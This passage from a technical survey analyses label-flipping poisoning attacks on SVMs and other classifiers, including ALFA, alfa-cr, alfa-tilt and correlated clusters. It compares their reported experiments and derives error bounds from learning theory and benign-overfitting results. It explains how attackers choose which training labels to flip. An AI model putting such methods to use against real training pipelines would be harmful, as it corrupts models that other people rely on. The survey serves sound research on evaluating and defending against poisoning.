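| Straight, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Parabolic, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Parabolic, RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

ALFA does the most damage in every row. With a linear SVM on the straight pattern, it raises the error from 1.8% to 21.8%, compared with 9.5% for farthest-first and 1.9% for random flips. Refitting matters most for the RBF kernel on the parabolic pattern, where farthest-first raises the error only 3.5 points more than random flips do, and ALFA raises it almost 28 points more than farthest-first. The 48.0% error for a linear SVM on the parabolic pattern overstates the attack's effect, because no straight line separates those classes and the error was already 23.5%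 before the attack.

These results support the claim that ALFA raises test error. They don't test the rest of the reasoning, because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report neither the loss on S′ nor the loss on S. Chang and colleagues also complain that papers in this literature usually measure an attack only by test error.

The experiments on real data used ten data sets, with 60 repetitions of each. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert recorded what percentage of the labels they had to flip before the test error reached 50%, so a lower figure means a more efficient attack. With 200 training examples, the results were:

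| Data set | RBF, random | RBF, farthest-first | RBF, ALFA | Linear, farthest-first | Linear, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| connect-4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| acoustic | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| seismic | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| ijcnn1 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| letter | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
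| a9a | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| dna | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| gisette | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| satimage | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 25.5 |

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten data sets, and it did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 and 300 training examples.

Some of the lowest figures are low largely because the classifiers were weak. The researchers' plots of error against flips start at 35% error for covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1 with the RBF kernel, and at 30% for letter, which suggests that these SVMs were doing badly before any attack. The covtype classifier had learned so little that random flips of 6.6% of the labels, about 13 out of 200, were enough to bring its error to 50%. With 100 training examples, two or three random flips were enough.

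ALFA reached 50% error on five of the ten data sets, including covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1, by flipping at most 10% of the labels. On dna and satimage, where the plots start at 0% error, it had to flip 17.0% and 22.3%, still far fewer than the 40.9% and 41.8% that random flipping needed. These two results are probably the better guide to what ALFA does to a working classifier.

With the linear kernel, ALFA has no clear advantage. Farthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on connect-4, seismic, letter and a9a, and the two tied on gisette. On dna, random flipping needed the fewest, at 42.5%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels, but their table supports this only for RBF. A likely explanation is that a straight boundary can't bend around far-off flipped points, whose hinge loss grows with distance, so refitting has less to correct.

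At high flip rates, farthest-first sometimes pushed the RBF error above 50% on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while ALFA kept it at about 50%. The researchers count this in ALFA's favour, because a two-class classifier that is wrong most of the time becomes useful again if someone reverses its predictions. But a learner who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to reverse them. The bilevel problem's objective is to maximise test loss, so farthest-first may well have been the better attack in those cases.

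### Attacks that aim at the damage more directly

In their 2015 follow-up, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared ALFA with three other attacks.

The first, alfa-cr, keeps the stated objective g(S, f′) but lets each label take any value in a range instead of only −1 or +1. The attacker can then calculate how a tiny change in each label would affect the SVM and its loss on the original labels, and use this gradient to adjust the labels so that the loss increases. At regular intervals, alfa-cr flips the labels that have moved most, until it has used up the budget. The calculation assumes that the same examples support the boundary throughout each small change, so the attack has to update the SVM after every step.

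The second, alfa-tilt, tries to turn the boundary as far as possible. It generates many candidate sets of flips, favouring examples that the original SVM classifies reliably and that a randomly drawn boundary also puts on the correct side. It retrains on each set and keeps the one with the largest angle between the old and new weights. The printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would favour the smallest turn. The angle is another surrogate objective. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues justify it with earlier work that links the angle to robustness if the data are spread uniformly in the kernel's feature space, which real data need not be.

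Correlated clusters comes closest to measuring the damage directly. It starts from randomly chosen single flips and builds them into sets by trying random additions and reversals. After each trial, it retrains the SVM and counts the SVM's errors on S with the original labels. It keeps only a small population of the most damaging sets. This method can find flips that are damaging only in combination, but the retraining makes it much slower than ALFA.

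The artificial data again had a straight or a parabolic boundary, this time with 200 training examples, 20 flips and 800 test examples. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| Data and kernel | No flips | Best of ten random draws | Farthest-first | ALFA | alfa-cr | alfa-tilt | Correlated clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Straight, RBF | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 11.9 |
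| Parabolic, linear | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Parabolic, RBF | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 21.8 |

With a linear kernel on the straight pattern, ALFA did slightly less damage than the best of ten random draws. Ten draws make a stronger baseline than the usual single random flip set, but an attack that plans its flips ought to beat it. Correlated clusters raised the error to 10.0%, about three times ALFA's increase. With the RBF kernel on the parabolic pattern, ALFA did much better, raising the error to 14.6% against 5.9% for the random draws, though correlated clusters reached 21.8%. ALFA tied for first only in the row where a linear SVM already misclassified a quarter of the test examples.

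So a set of flips can score well on ALFA's objective and still do much less damage than is possible. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall comes from the objective, because the attacks also search differently. ALFA may miss better flips because its objective ranks them too low, or because its alternation stops too early. Separating these explanations would require scoring the flips found by correlated clusters with ALFA's objective. If they scored worse than ALFA's flips, the objective would be the cause. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues don't report this comparison.

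Although alfa-cr works directly on g(S, f′), it did less damage than ALFA in both parabolic rows, which suggests that a better objective is not enough. No single attack was best throughout. With the RBF kernel, alfa-tilt came first on the straight pattern but last among the four planned attacks on the parabolic pattern.

The differences were smaller on real data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used five data sets with 500 training examples each, and chose C and the kernel width by cross-validation to make it less likely that poor settings would exaggerate the damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, all four planned attacks raised the error to close to 50%, while the simple strategies barely raised it to 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall, with almost 50% error on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel. ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1 with far less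 computation. Farthest-first again worked fairly well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones.

### Later tests of the same idea

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* reports a more recent comparison with the opposite result. It tests ALFA, alfa-tilt and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues, which flips one label at a time, choosing each flip by the damage it does on held-out data. The data set, Moon, consists of two interlocking crescents, and the accuracies are averages over five runs of an ordinary RBF-kernel SVM.

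| Labels flipped | ALFA | alfa-tilt | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 82.2% |

Here the attack that measures damage on held-out data did the least harm at every flip rate. This may be because it searches for flips one at a time and can miss those that only work together. Paudice and colleagues also designed it for linear classifiers, and no straight line separates two interlocking crescents. Choosing flips by the right quantity doesn't help much if the search is poor.

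Chang and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence on training fit. They ran ALFA against RBF-kernel SVMs on ten tabular data sets and measured accuracy on both the poisoned training set and clean test data. Test accuracy fell much faster than training accuracy under ALFA, as the usual account predicts, whereas the two fell at a similar rate under random flips. With 10% of the labels flipped, ALFA lowered test accuracy by 3.2 to 10.9 percentage points, or about 7 on average, while random flips lowered it by about 1.

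They also propose Falfa, a faster version of ALFA for neural networks. It replaces the hinge loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for such networks, which penalises a low predicted probability for the given label. The sorting rule is even simpler than ALFA's. Falfa flips the labels of the examples whose log-odds have moved furthest away from the correct class. It starts from random flips and usually settles after two rounds. At a 10% flip rate, its average damage was about the same as ALFA's, but the results differed a lot between data sets. On phoneme, the damage was 11.6 points for Falfa and 6.8 for ALFA, while on yeast it was 2.3 for Falfa and 10.4 for ALFA. Falfa was tested on a small neural network and ALFA on an SVM, so we can't tell from this comparison which attack chooses better labels.

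Yeast is the hardest of the ten data sets, with a test accuracy of about 66% before any attack. As the flip rate rose, the attacks had a limited effect on test accuracy, but accuracy on the poisoned training set went up. Chang and colleagues think that once test accuracy is close to chance, such an attack can improve its objective further only by making the poisoned data easier to fit. The objective can keep improving after the attack stops doing more damage because it does not measure damage.

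On the Enron emails, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested a variant of ALFA in which the attacker takes examples from the test set, flips their labels and adds them to the training data. This ought to favour the attacker, because the model trains on wrong labels for the same examples it is tested on. With 3% poisoned data and a defence that removes outlying inputs, the test error rose by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for attacks that could also write the inputs. The researchers concluded that an attacker who controls only the labels has little power by comparison. However, they tested this variant on just one data set, and a weak implementation could account for part of the gap.

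Vasu and colleagues keep ALFA's objective but use validation error to choose the final labels. Their attack first narrows the training set to a smaller pool, mostly of examples that a decision-tree model already fits well. It then alternates between sorting and refitting, as ALFA does, and records the validation error after every round. It returns the labels from the round with the highest error, which need not be the last round or the one with the largest gain.

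This attack worked well against logistic regression, a linear classifier, on most of the six data sets. On banknote, a data set of genuine and forged banknotes, the error rose from 1.9% to 10.5% with 10% of the labels flipped, 22.3% with 20% and 53.5% with 30%. An earlier attack by Zhao, An and colleagues reached 9.3%, 20.2% and 32.0%. On the malware collection EMBER, the final error was 53.9%, but it was already 41.1% before the attack.

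Their results for LightGBM, a flexible model built from many decision trees, look very different. With 30% of the labels flipped, its error was between 28% and 32% on four of the five data sets in that comparison, whichever model the attacker had used to choose the flips. A model that fitted every label in S′, including the flipped ones, would have about this error on S. If that explains the figures, they may be a poor guide to how LightGBM would do on new inputs.

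## How much test error a low training error allows

A classifier that fits every label in S′ disagrees with S only where the attacker flipped a label, so its clean training error equals the flip rate, whether the attacker chose the flips with ALFA or at random. A good fit to S′ therefore limits the damage, at least on the training inputs. When the fit is imperfect, we can find this limit by counting errors.

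### Counting errors on both sets of labels

Let a be the share of training examples whose labels the attacker flipped and whose wrong labels the classifier fits. Let b be the share with correct labels that the classifier fails to fit. With two classes, every example falls into one of four groups:

| Group | Share of examples | Error on S′? | Error on S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| flipped, fitted | a | no | yes |
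| flipped, not fitted | η − a | yes | no |
| not flipped, not fitted | b | yes | yes |
| not flipped, fitted | 1 − η − b | no | no |

The clean training error is a + b, and the error on S′ is η − a + b. Subtracting one from the other gives

clean training error = error on S′ + 2a − η.

Since a can't exceed η, the clean training error is at most the error on S′ plus η. Call this the η limit. It holds for any classifier, however the learner found it. (With more than two classes, a classifier can get a flipped example wrong under both labels, which changes the equation but not the limit.)

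If the attacker flips 10% of the labels and the classifier gets 2% of S′ wrong, its clean training error is at most 12%. An attacker who wants a clean training error of 30% must accept an error of at least 20% on S′. Beyond η, maximising test loss conflicts with keeping training loss low, because every further point of clean training error requires at least one more point of error on S′.

The η limit also applies if we know only the training loss. The average hinge loss is never smaller than the error rate, so if the training loss is 0.05 and 10% of the labels are flipped, the clean training error is at most 15%.

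Test error is the clean training error plus the generalisation gap. So if test error exceeds η, the classifier fails to fit some correct labels in S′, does worse on new inputs than on its training inputs, or both.

### What the learner's choice adds

The η limit doesn't say how large the error on S′ will be. For a learner that minimises the number of errors, it can't exceed η if the original classifier makes no mistakes on S. If the original classifier gets a share e₀ of S wrong, the same argument puts the ceiling at e₀ + η. Adding η again gives

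clean training error ≤ e₀ + 2η.

When e₀ is zero, this 2η limit arises because each fitted flip can cause two clean errors, one at the flipped example and one elsewhere. Fitting the wrong label removes one error on S′ compared with the original classifier, so the learner can make at most one new error on a correct label without doing worse on S′ than that classifier.

The ten-input example, where e₀ is zero and η is 20%, gives these figures:

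| Labels flipped | Learner | a | b | Error on S′ | Clean training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | counts errors | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 and 8 | counts errors | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 9 and 10 | counts errors | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 and 10 | linear SVM | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

All four rows satisfy the η limit, but the SVM's 50% exceeds the 2η limit of 40%. The SVM minimises hinge loss plus a complexity penalty, so it can return a classifier that makes more errors on S′.

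A single flip can be enough. Suppose the input at 10 were at 20 instead, and only its label is flipped, so that η is 10%. With a large C, the original SVM has a hinge loss of 30 at that input. A constant score of −1 has a total loss of 8, from the four correct labels at 6 to 9, and no straight line does better. The clean training error is again 50%, although the 2η limit for an error-counting learner would be 20%. The error on S′ is 40%, so the fit is poor.

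A more flexible classifier could have fitted the wrong label at 20 on its own, with a clean training error of only 10%. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang warn of a similar effect when attackers add examples. A stronger complexity penalty can make the model more vulnerable, even though it reduces the influence of any single example, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples.

SVMs do obey a looser limit. Suppose the original SVM has zero loss on S, and let m̄ be its average margin on the examples whose labels the attacker flips. Its average loss on S′ is then η(1 + m̄). The poisoned SVM's training objective can't be higher than the original SVM's on the same labels, and its error on S′ can't be higher than its average loss. Adding η as before gives

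clean training error ≤ η(2 + m̄) + ‖w₀‖² / (2Cn),

where w₀ holds the original SVM's weights. The last term is its complexity penalty, rescaled, and is small when C or n is large. If every flipped example had a margin of 1, the limit would be about 3η. For the flips at 9 and 10, the average margin is 8 and the formula gives at least 200%, which is no limit at all. This fits with the fairly good results of farthest-first against linear SVMs.

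### Checking the limits against experiments

In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's experiments on artificial data, ALFA had its largest effect on an RBF-kernel SVM, raising its test error from 5.1% to 40.8% with 20% of the labels flipped. By the η limit, the error on S′ and the generalisation gap must add up to at least 20.8 percentage points. If the SVM fitted S′ perfectly, all of this was the generalisation gap. If there was no gap, the SVM misclassified over a fifth of S′, roughly as the original classifier would have. The researchers don't report the error on S′, so we can't tell where the result lies between these extremes. In either case, a good fit to the wrong labels explains only about half of the 40.8% test error.

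The same result is compatible with the 2η limit if the original SVM's error on S was close to its 5.1% test error, which would put the limit at about 45.1%. In later experiments by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, the correlated clusters attack came even closer to the limit. It flipped 10% of the labels and raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%, against a limit of about 22.5%.

Other results are well above 2η. On dna, where the RBF-kernel SVM started with almost no test error, ALFA raised the error to 50% by flipping 17.0% of the labels. A learner that minimised the number of training errors and had no generalisation gap could not have exceeded about 34%. The other 16 points must come from a generalisation gap or from the SVM minimising hinge loss instead of the number of errors, and both are plausible with only 200 training examples.

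### The same count in hinge loss

Hinge loss gives no such upper bound. For any score s, the losses under the two possible labels are max(0, 1 − s) and max(0, 1 + s), which sum to at least 2. If a classifier fits a flipped label with zero loss, its loss under the correct label is therefore at least 2. If it fits all of S′ with zero loss, its average loss on S is at least 2η, whereas its error rate on S is exactly η.

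In general, using the function J from the ALFA sorting rule,

average loss on S = average loss on S′ + (1/n) · Σ J(mᵢ), summed over the flipped examples.

Here mᵢ is the poisoned classifier's margin on example i, measured against the wrong label. A flipped example adds at most one to the error count, but the loss it adds under the correct label, J(mᵢ), has no maximum and grows as the classifier fits the wrong label more confidently.

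When the labels at 6 and 7 are flipped, the linear SVM with a large C has the score 2x − 15. It fits S′ with zero loss, but under the correct labels its loss is 4 at input 6 and 2 at input 7. The average loss on S is therefore 0.6, and the error rate is 20%. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the average loss on S to 4.2 without changing the boundary, the training loss or the error rate.

An SVM doesn't gain from scaling up its scores, because this would increase the complexity penalty. The penalty also limits the size of the weights. A score of zero everywhere has a loss of 1 on each example, so the minimum of the SVM's objective can't exceed Cn, and ‖w‖ can't exceed √(2Cn). If a learner minimises cross-entropy without a penalty, larger scores lower its training loss even after it has fitted every label in S′, and they raise its loss on the correct labels of the flipped examples. Test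 loss can rise in the same way, without any new test errors, if the classifier also gets nearby new inputs wrong. An attacker whose stated aim is a high test loss can therefore appear to be succeeding long after the error rate has stopped changing.

### How much error an attacker can force on any learner

The limits so far have been upper bounds on the damage an attacker can do to a particular kind of learner. Learning theorists have also looked for lower bounds, meaning an error that an attacker can force on any learner, even one with unlimited data and computing time.

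In a model introduced by Leslie Valiant, each example a learner requests has a probability η of being supplied by an adversary, who may choose any input with any label. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, under this model and for almost any set of possible classification rules, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 25% when η is 20%.

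The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Take η = 20% and four inputs, u, v, w and x. Under rule A, u and v are positive and the others are negative. Under rule B, v and w are positive and the others are negative, so the rules disagree only about u and w.

The adversary supplies one in five of the positive examples that the learner receives. If rule A is correct, let 25% of genuine positives be u and 75% be v, and let the adversary always supply w. The learner's positives are then 20% u, 60% v and 20% w. If rule B is correct, let 25% of genuine positives be w and 75% be v, and let the adversary always supply u, which gives the learner the same mix. The same construction works for the negatives, with x in place of v. More data can't help, because the data look the same under both rules. If the learner classifies u as negative, it gets 25% of the positives wrong under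 rule A, and if it classifies u as positive, it gets 25% of the negatives wrong under rule B.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite 2η as a lower bound on test error under adversarial label noise, and mistakenly cite η/(1 − η) as the bound under stochastic label noise. Kearns and Li explicitly contrast their result with random label errors, which a learner can overcome at any rate below one half if it has enough data and finitely many rules to choose from. Experiments by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also contradict the stochastic bound. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, one of their linear SVMs had a test error of 1.9%, below the supposed minimum of 25%.

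In Valiant's model of malicious noise, an adversary can arbitrarily corrupt a random subset of the examples, as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* In "nasty" noise, the adversary also chooses the subset.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced this stronger adversary, who sees the whole sample before replacing a share η of it. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial set of rules. They also proved that a learner can get as close to 2η as it likes, given enough data, if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.)

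Blanc (2026) shows in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the argument for the floor needs only label changes. In the argument, two rules disagree about a single input that makes up 2η of the data, or 40% when η is 20%. The attacker flips the labels on half of that input's copies, so the learner sees equal numbers of positive and negative labels there, whichever rule is correct. Whatever it predicts for that input will be wrong on 40% of fresh examples under one of the two rules. Flipping 8 and 9 in the ten-input example creates the same kind of tie.

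For flipped labels, then, an error-counting learner with e₀ = 0 has a test error of at most 2η. No learner that gives each input a fixed prediction can guarantee a lower error in the worst case, because some rule and some distribution of inputs allow this much damage. An attacker facing an ordinary data set may achieve far less.

A learner can do better by randomising. If it predicts positive half the time at the disputed input, its error is 20% under either rule instead of 40% under one of them. Blanc worked out how far this goes for each kind of adversary. The figures are the best guarantees possible, apart from an excess that shrinks with more data:

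| Adversary | Fixed predictions | Randomised predictions | At η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious: gets random examples, changes inputs and labels | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 25% and 12.5% |
| Nasty: picks the examples, changes inputs and labels | 2η | 1.5η | 40% and 30% |
| Nasty, labels only | 2η | η | 40% and 20% |

The 1.5η falls to η if the learner knows the input distribution, since it can then check whether the adversary has tampered with the inputs. Randomising helps even a learner that must make fixed predictions, provided no single input is very common. The learner can draw one random prediction for each input and keep it, and the errors average out across inputs.

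Blanc also points out that the error guarantee depends on which labels we use to score the learner. Minimising training errors achieves the best possible error, about η, when we score against the corrupted labels, but guarantees only 2η against the correct ones. The randomising learner achieves about η against the correct labels by not fitting the corrupted labels as closely as possible.

Low training error can still be good evidence of low test error when the corruption is rare enough. Kearns and Li show that if the malicious error rate is below a quarter of the test error the learner will tolerate, the learner only needs to find a rule whose training error is at most half the tolerated error. For a tolerated error of 20%, that means a malicious rate under 5% and a training error of at most 10% in each class. This guarantee includes the generalisation gap, so the sample has to grow with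 the logarithm of the number of rules considered.

### Attackers who drive the training loss up

An attacker who adds examples has a reason to do the opposite of what the usual account describes. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who adds εn poisoned examples, P, to n clean ones and can't alter the clean ones. For any classifier f,

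test loss ≈ (1/n) · Σ V over S ≤ (1/n) · Σ V over S and P together.

The approximation assumes a small generalisation gap, which the researchers justify for suitably regularised models. The inequality holds because losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned examples can't reduce the sum. The total training loss is therefore an approximate upper bound on the test loss, and an attack that leaves the training loss low can't have raised the test loss much.

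Their "min-max" attack is therefore designed to maximise the training loss that remains after the learner has minimised it. It repeatedly finds the example with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model. The defender first discards outliers, so the attacker must choose from the examples that would survive. The procedure produces both an attack and an estimate of the most damage that any such attack could do.

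Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that, against a defence that knows the true centre of each class, 30% poison could raise the test error on a data set of handwritten 1s and 7s to at most 7%. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. When the defence had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and the error on the handwritten digits reached 40% with 30% poison. The bound on test loss is close to the true value only if the model fits the poison well.

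Counting errors instead of loss gives another comparison with flips. If the original classifier makes no errors on S, it makes at most εn errors after the attacker adds εn examples. A learner that minimises the number of training errors therefore also makes at most εn, so its error on S is at most ε. The poison's share of the enlarged training set is η = ε/(1 + ε), so ε = η/(1 − η), which is the same bound as for malicious errors.

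Flipping labels can do up to twice as much damage as adding the same number of mislabelled examples, because each flip also removes a correct label. If an attacker adds one mislabelled copy of an example, the correct original cancels it out and a second copy is needed to put the wrong label in the majority, whereas a single flip leaves only the wrong label.

This removal is also why the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues fails for label-contamination attacks. Their inequality requires every clean example to be in the training set, and S′ doesn't contain the flipped examples with their correct labels. The training loss still limits the loss on the examples that the attacker left alone, but not on the flipped ones. With the labels of 6 and 7 flipped, the linear SVM has a training loss of zero and an average loss of 0.6 on S. For error rates we can repair the bound by adding η, but no fixed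 correction works for hinge loss.

Choosing flips to raise the training loss also works poorly. For the error-counting learner, the flips at 9 and 10 raise that loss but are harmless.

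## Models flexible enough to fit every wrong label

A learner flexible enough to fit every label in S′ has a training loss close to zero whether the attack is devastating, useless or absent, so a low training loss is no evidence of damage. The clean training error is fixed at η, and the generalisation gap determines whether the test error is above or below η.

### Networks that fit random labels

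*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, in classical learning theory, a model simple enough to generalise well should have a high training error on random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this on standard image networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one while keeping the training settings the same.

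| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

With correct labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. Randomising the labels changed training accuracy by less than one percentage point, while test accuracy fell by 40 to 76 points, to the level of guessing. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

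In a second experiment, which is closer to a label attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class at a probability they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that probability increased. The networks evidently learned what they could from the remaining correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

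Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The network computes Σ wⱼ max(0, a·x − bⱼ), where every hidden unit shares the direction a but has its own threshold bⱼ. If the training inputs are sorted by a·x and one threshold is placed just below each, the first unit is active on every input, the second on all but the first input, and so on. Then w₁ can be chosen to give the first input its label, w₂ to give the second input its label without changing the output for the first, and so on. This works whether or not the labels are right. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the construction needs just over 100,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

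### One neighbour or many

The nearest-neighbour classifier is simple enough that we can work out how fitting wrong labels affects its predictions on new inputs. It gives each input the majority label among the k closest training examples. With k = 1, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero whatever the labels are.

Suppose the two classes are so well separated that all the neighbours of a new input belong to its class, and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A single neighbour then gives the wrong answer with probability η. A vote among k neighbours is wrong only if more than half of their labels are wrong. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, writes the probability of a wrong vote as P(Bin(k, η) > k/2), the chance of more than k/2 heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with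 probability η.

The table gives the results for η = 20%. In the last column, an attacker chooses which labels to flip. The inputs for that column are evenly spaced along a line, and the attacker flips (k + 1)/2 of every k consecutive labels in one stretch of the line, in a repeating pattern. Any k consecutive inputs in the stretch then have mostly wrong labels, so every vote there is wrong (ignoring the edges). The stretch contains a share 2ηk/(k + 1) of the data.

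| Neighbours voting (k) | Error on S′, random flips | Test error, random flips | Test error, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 10.4% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| 11 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 36.7% |
| 21 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 38.2% |

Under random flips, the classifier with 21 neighbours fits S′ worst but performs best on new data. Its predictions differ from almost every wrong label, which is why its training error is 20%. At k = 1, the low training loss and high test loss described in the usual account appear without any attacker, solely because the classifier uses a single neighbour.

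The ranking reverses when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Voting protects the learner as long as wrong labels are a local minority, but an attacker who flips just over half the labels in a neighbourhood also overrides the correct ones there. The damage approaches 2η as k grows, which is also the worst case for an error-counting learner.

Using a single neighbour is safer in this example only because the inputs are evenly spaced. With k = 1, each training example determines the prediction for every new input closer to it than to any other example, so an attacker would flip the labels of the examples with the largest regions. If the inputs are scattered at random along the line, the 20% of examples with the widest regions determine about 42% of new predictions. Flipping their labels gives a test error of about 42% with a training error of zero. These flips are also easy to find because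 no flip changes the effect of another.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learners by how their test error changes as the training set grows and a fixed share of its labels stays randomly wrong. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value and catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing. The paper introduced the term "tempered" for everything in between. For two well-separated classes and correct test labels, the test error approaches 0 when overfitting is benign, 50% when it is catastrophic, and a value between them when it is tempered.

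The one-neighbour rule is tempered, with a limit of η. The k-neighbour rule is also tempered for any fixed k, with a lower limit. If k grows slowly with the number of examples, for instance in proportion to its logarithm, the rule becomes benign but no longer fits the wrong labels.

Some learners manage both. Nikolaou built one that stores the training set as a look-up table. If it has seen an input before, it returns the stored label, right or wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the one feature that matters. He compared it with four standard learners on 4,096 artificial examples with 16 irrelevant features, where 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong depending on the relevant feature. All five had a training error of 0.1%. Their test errors exceeded the best possible one by very different amounts:

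| Learner | Excess test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Look-up table with voting | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| One nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 13.1 |

Across 120 combinations of learner, sample size and noise level, training error had a correlation of only 0.14 with excess test error. Nikolaou explains the differences by distinguishing the label noise a model stores from the noise it expresses. Every model that fits all the labels stores the same amount of noise, but that noise may or may not influence predictions on new inputs. He proposes measuring this influence by how much a prediction varies when the learner trains on a fresh sample. This variation had a correlation of 0.96 with excess test error.

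A random forest fits many wrong training labels, but they have little effect on its predictions for new inputs. Each tree trains on a random resample that contains about 63% of the examples, and a full-depth tree fits every label in its resample. Most trees therefore vote for the wrong label on a flipped training example, and so does the forest. On a new input, different trees rely on different nearby examples, so the trees that vote for the wrong label are usually outvoted.

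This probably explains why a random forest lost less accuracy than two linear models in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026). Khan and Abusaqer trained the three classifiers on 8,000 images and changed 20% of the labels to random wrong classes. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, logistic regression lost 7.05 percentage points of test accuracy, a linear SVM 4.95 and the random forest 0.75. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing, the losses were 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points. Linear models can't confine the effect of a wrong label to one image, because every label affects weights that they use for all images. Khan and Abusaqer call this an attack, but they drew the flips at random, so the forest's small losses are no evidence that it would withstand flips chosen by an attacker. They also don't report training accuracy, which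 would show whether the forest fitted the wrong labels.

#### When a perfect fit is harmless

The best-understood case of benign overfitting is linear regression with more weights than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training labels exactly, and the learner picks the one with the smallest norm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives the conditions for benign overfitting in terms of eigenvalues, which measure how much the inputs vary along different directions. There must be far more non-zero eigenvalues than examples, their sum must be small compared with the number of examples, and many of them must be tiny. The learner can then spread the adjustments that fit the noise over very many directions in which inputs barely vary. A new input has only a small component in each of those directions, so the adjustments hardly affect its prediction.

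Mallinar and colleagues worked out what happens in kernel regression when these conditions fail. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like 1/i^α with α > 1, the learner uses no complexity penalty, and the labels contain random noise of variance σ². The mean squared test error then approaches ασ², compared with σ² for a perfect predictor, so the overfitting is tempered. For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional inputs, α is (d + 1)/d and the excess error is σ²/d. It equals the full noise variance in one dimension and a tenth of it in ten dimensions. (The derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics, which their simulations support.)

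The eigenvalues of the RBF kernel shrink faster than any power law, and without a penalty its overfitting is catastrophic. Any fixed positive penalty makes it benign in the limit of infinite data. The RBF kernel did worst in most of the SVM attacks, but those SVMs had a penalty and only a few hundred examples, so the theory applies to them loosely at best.

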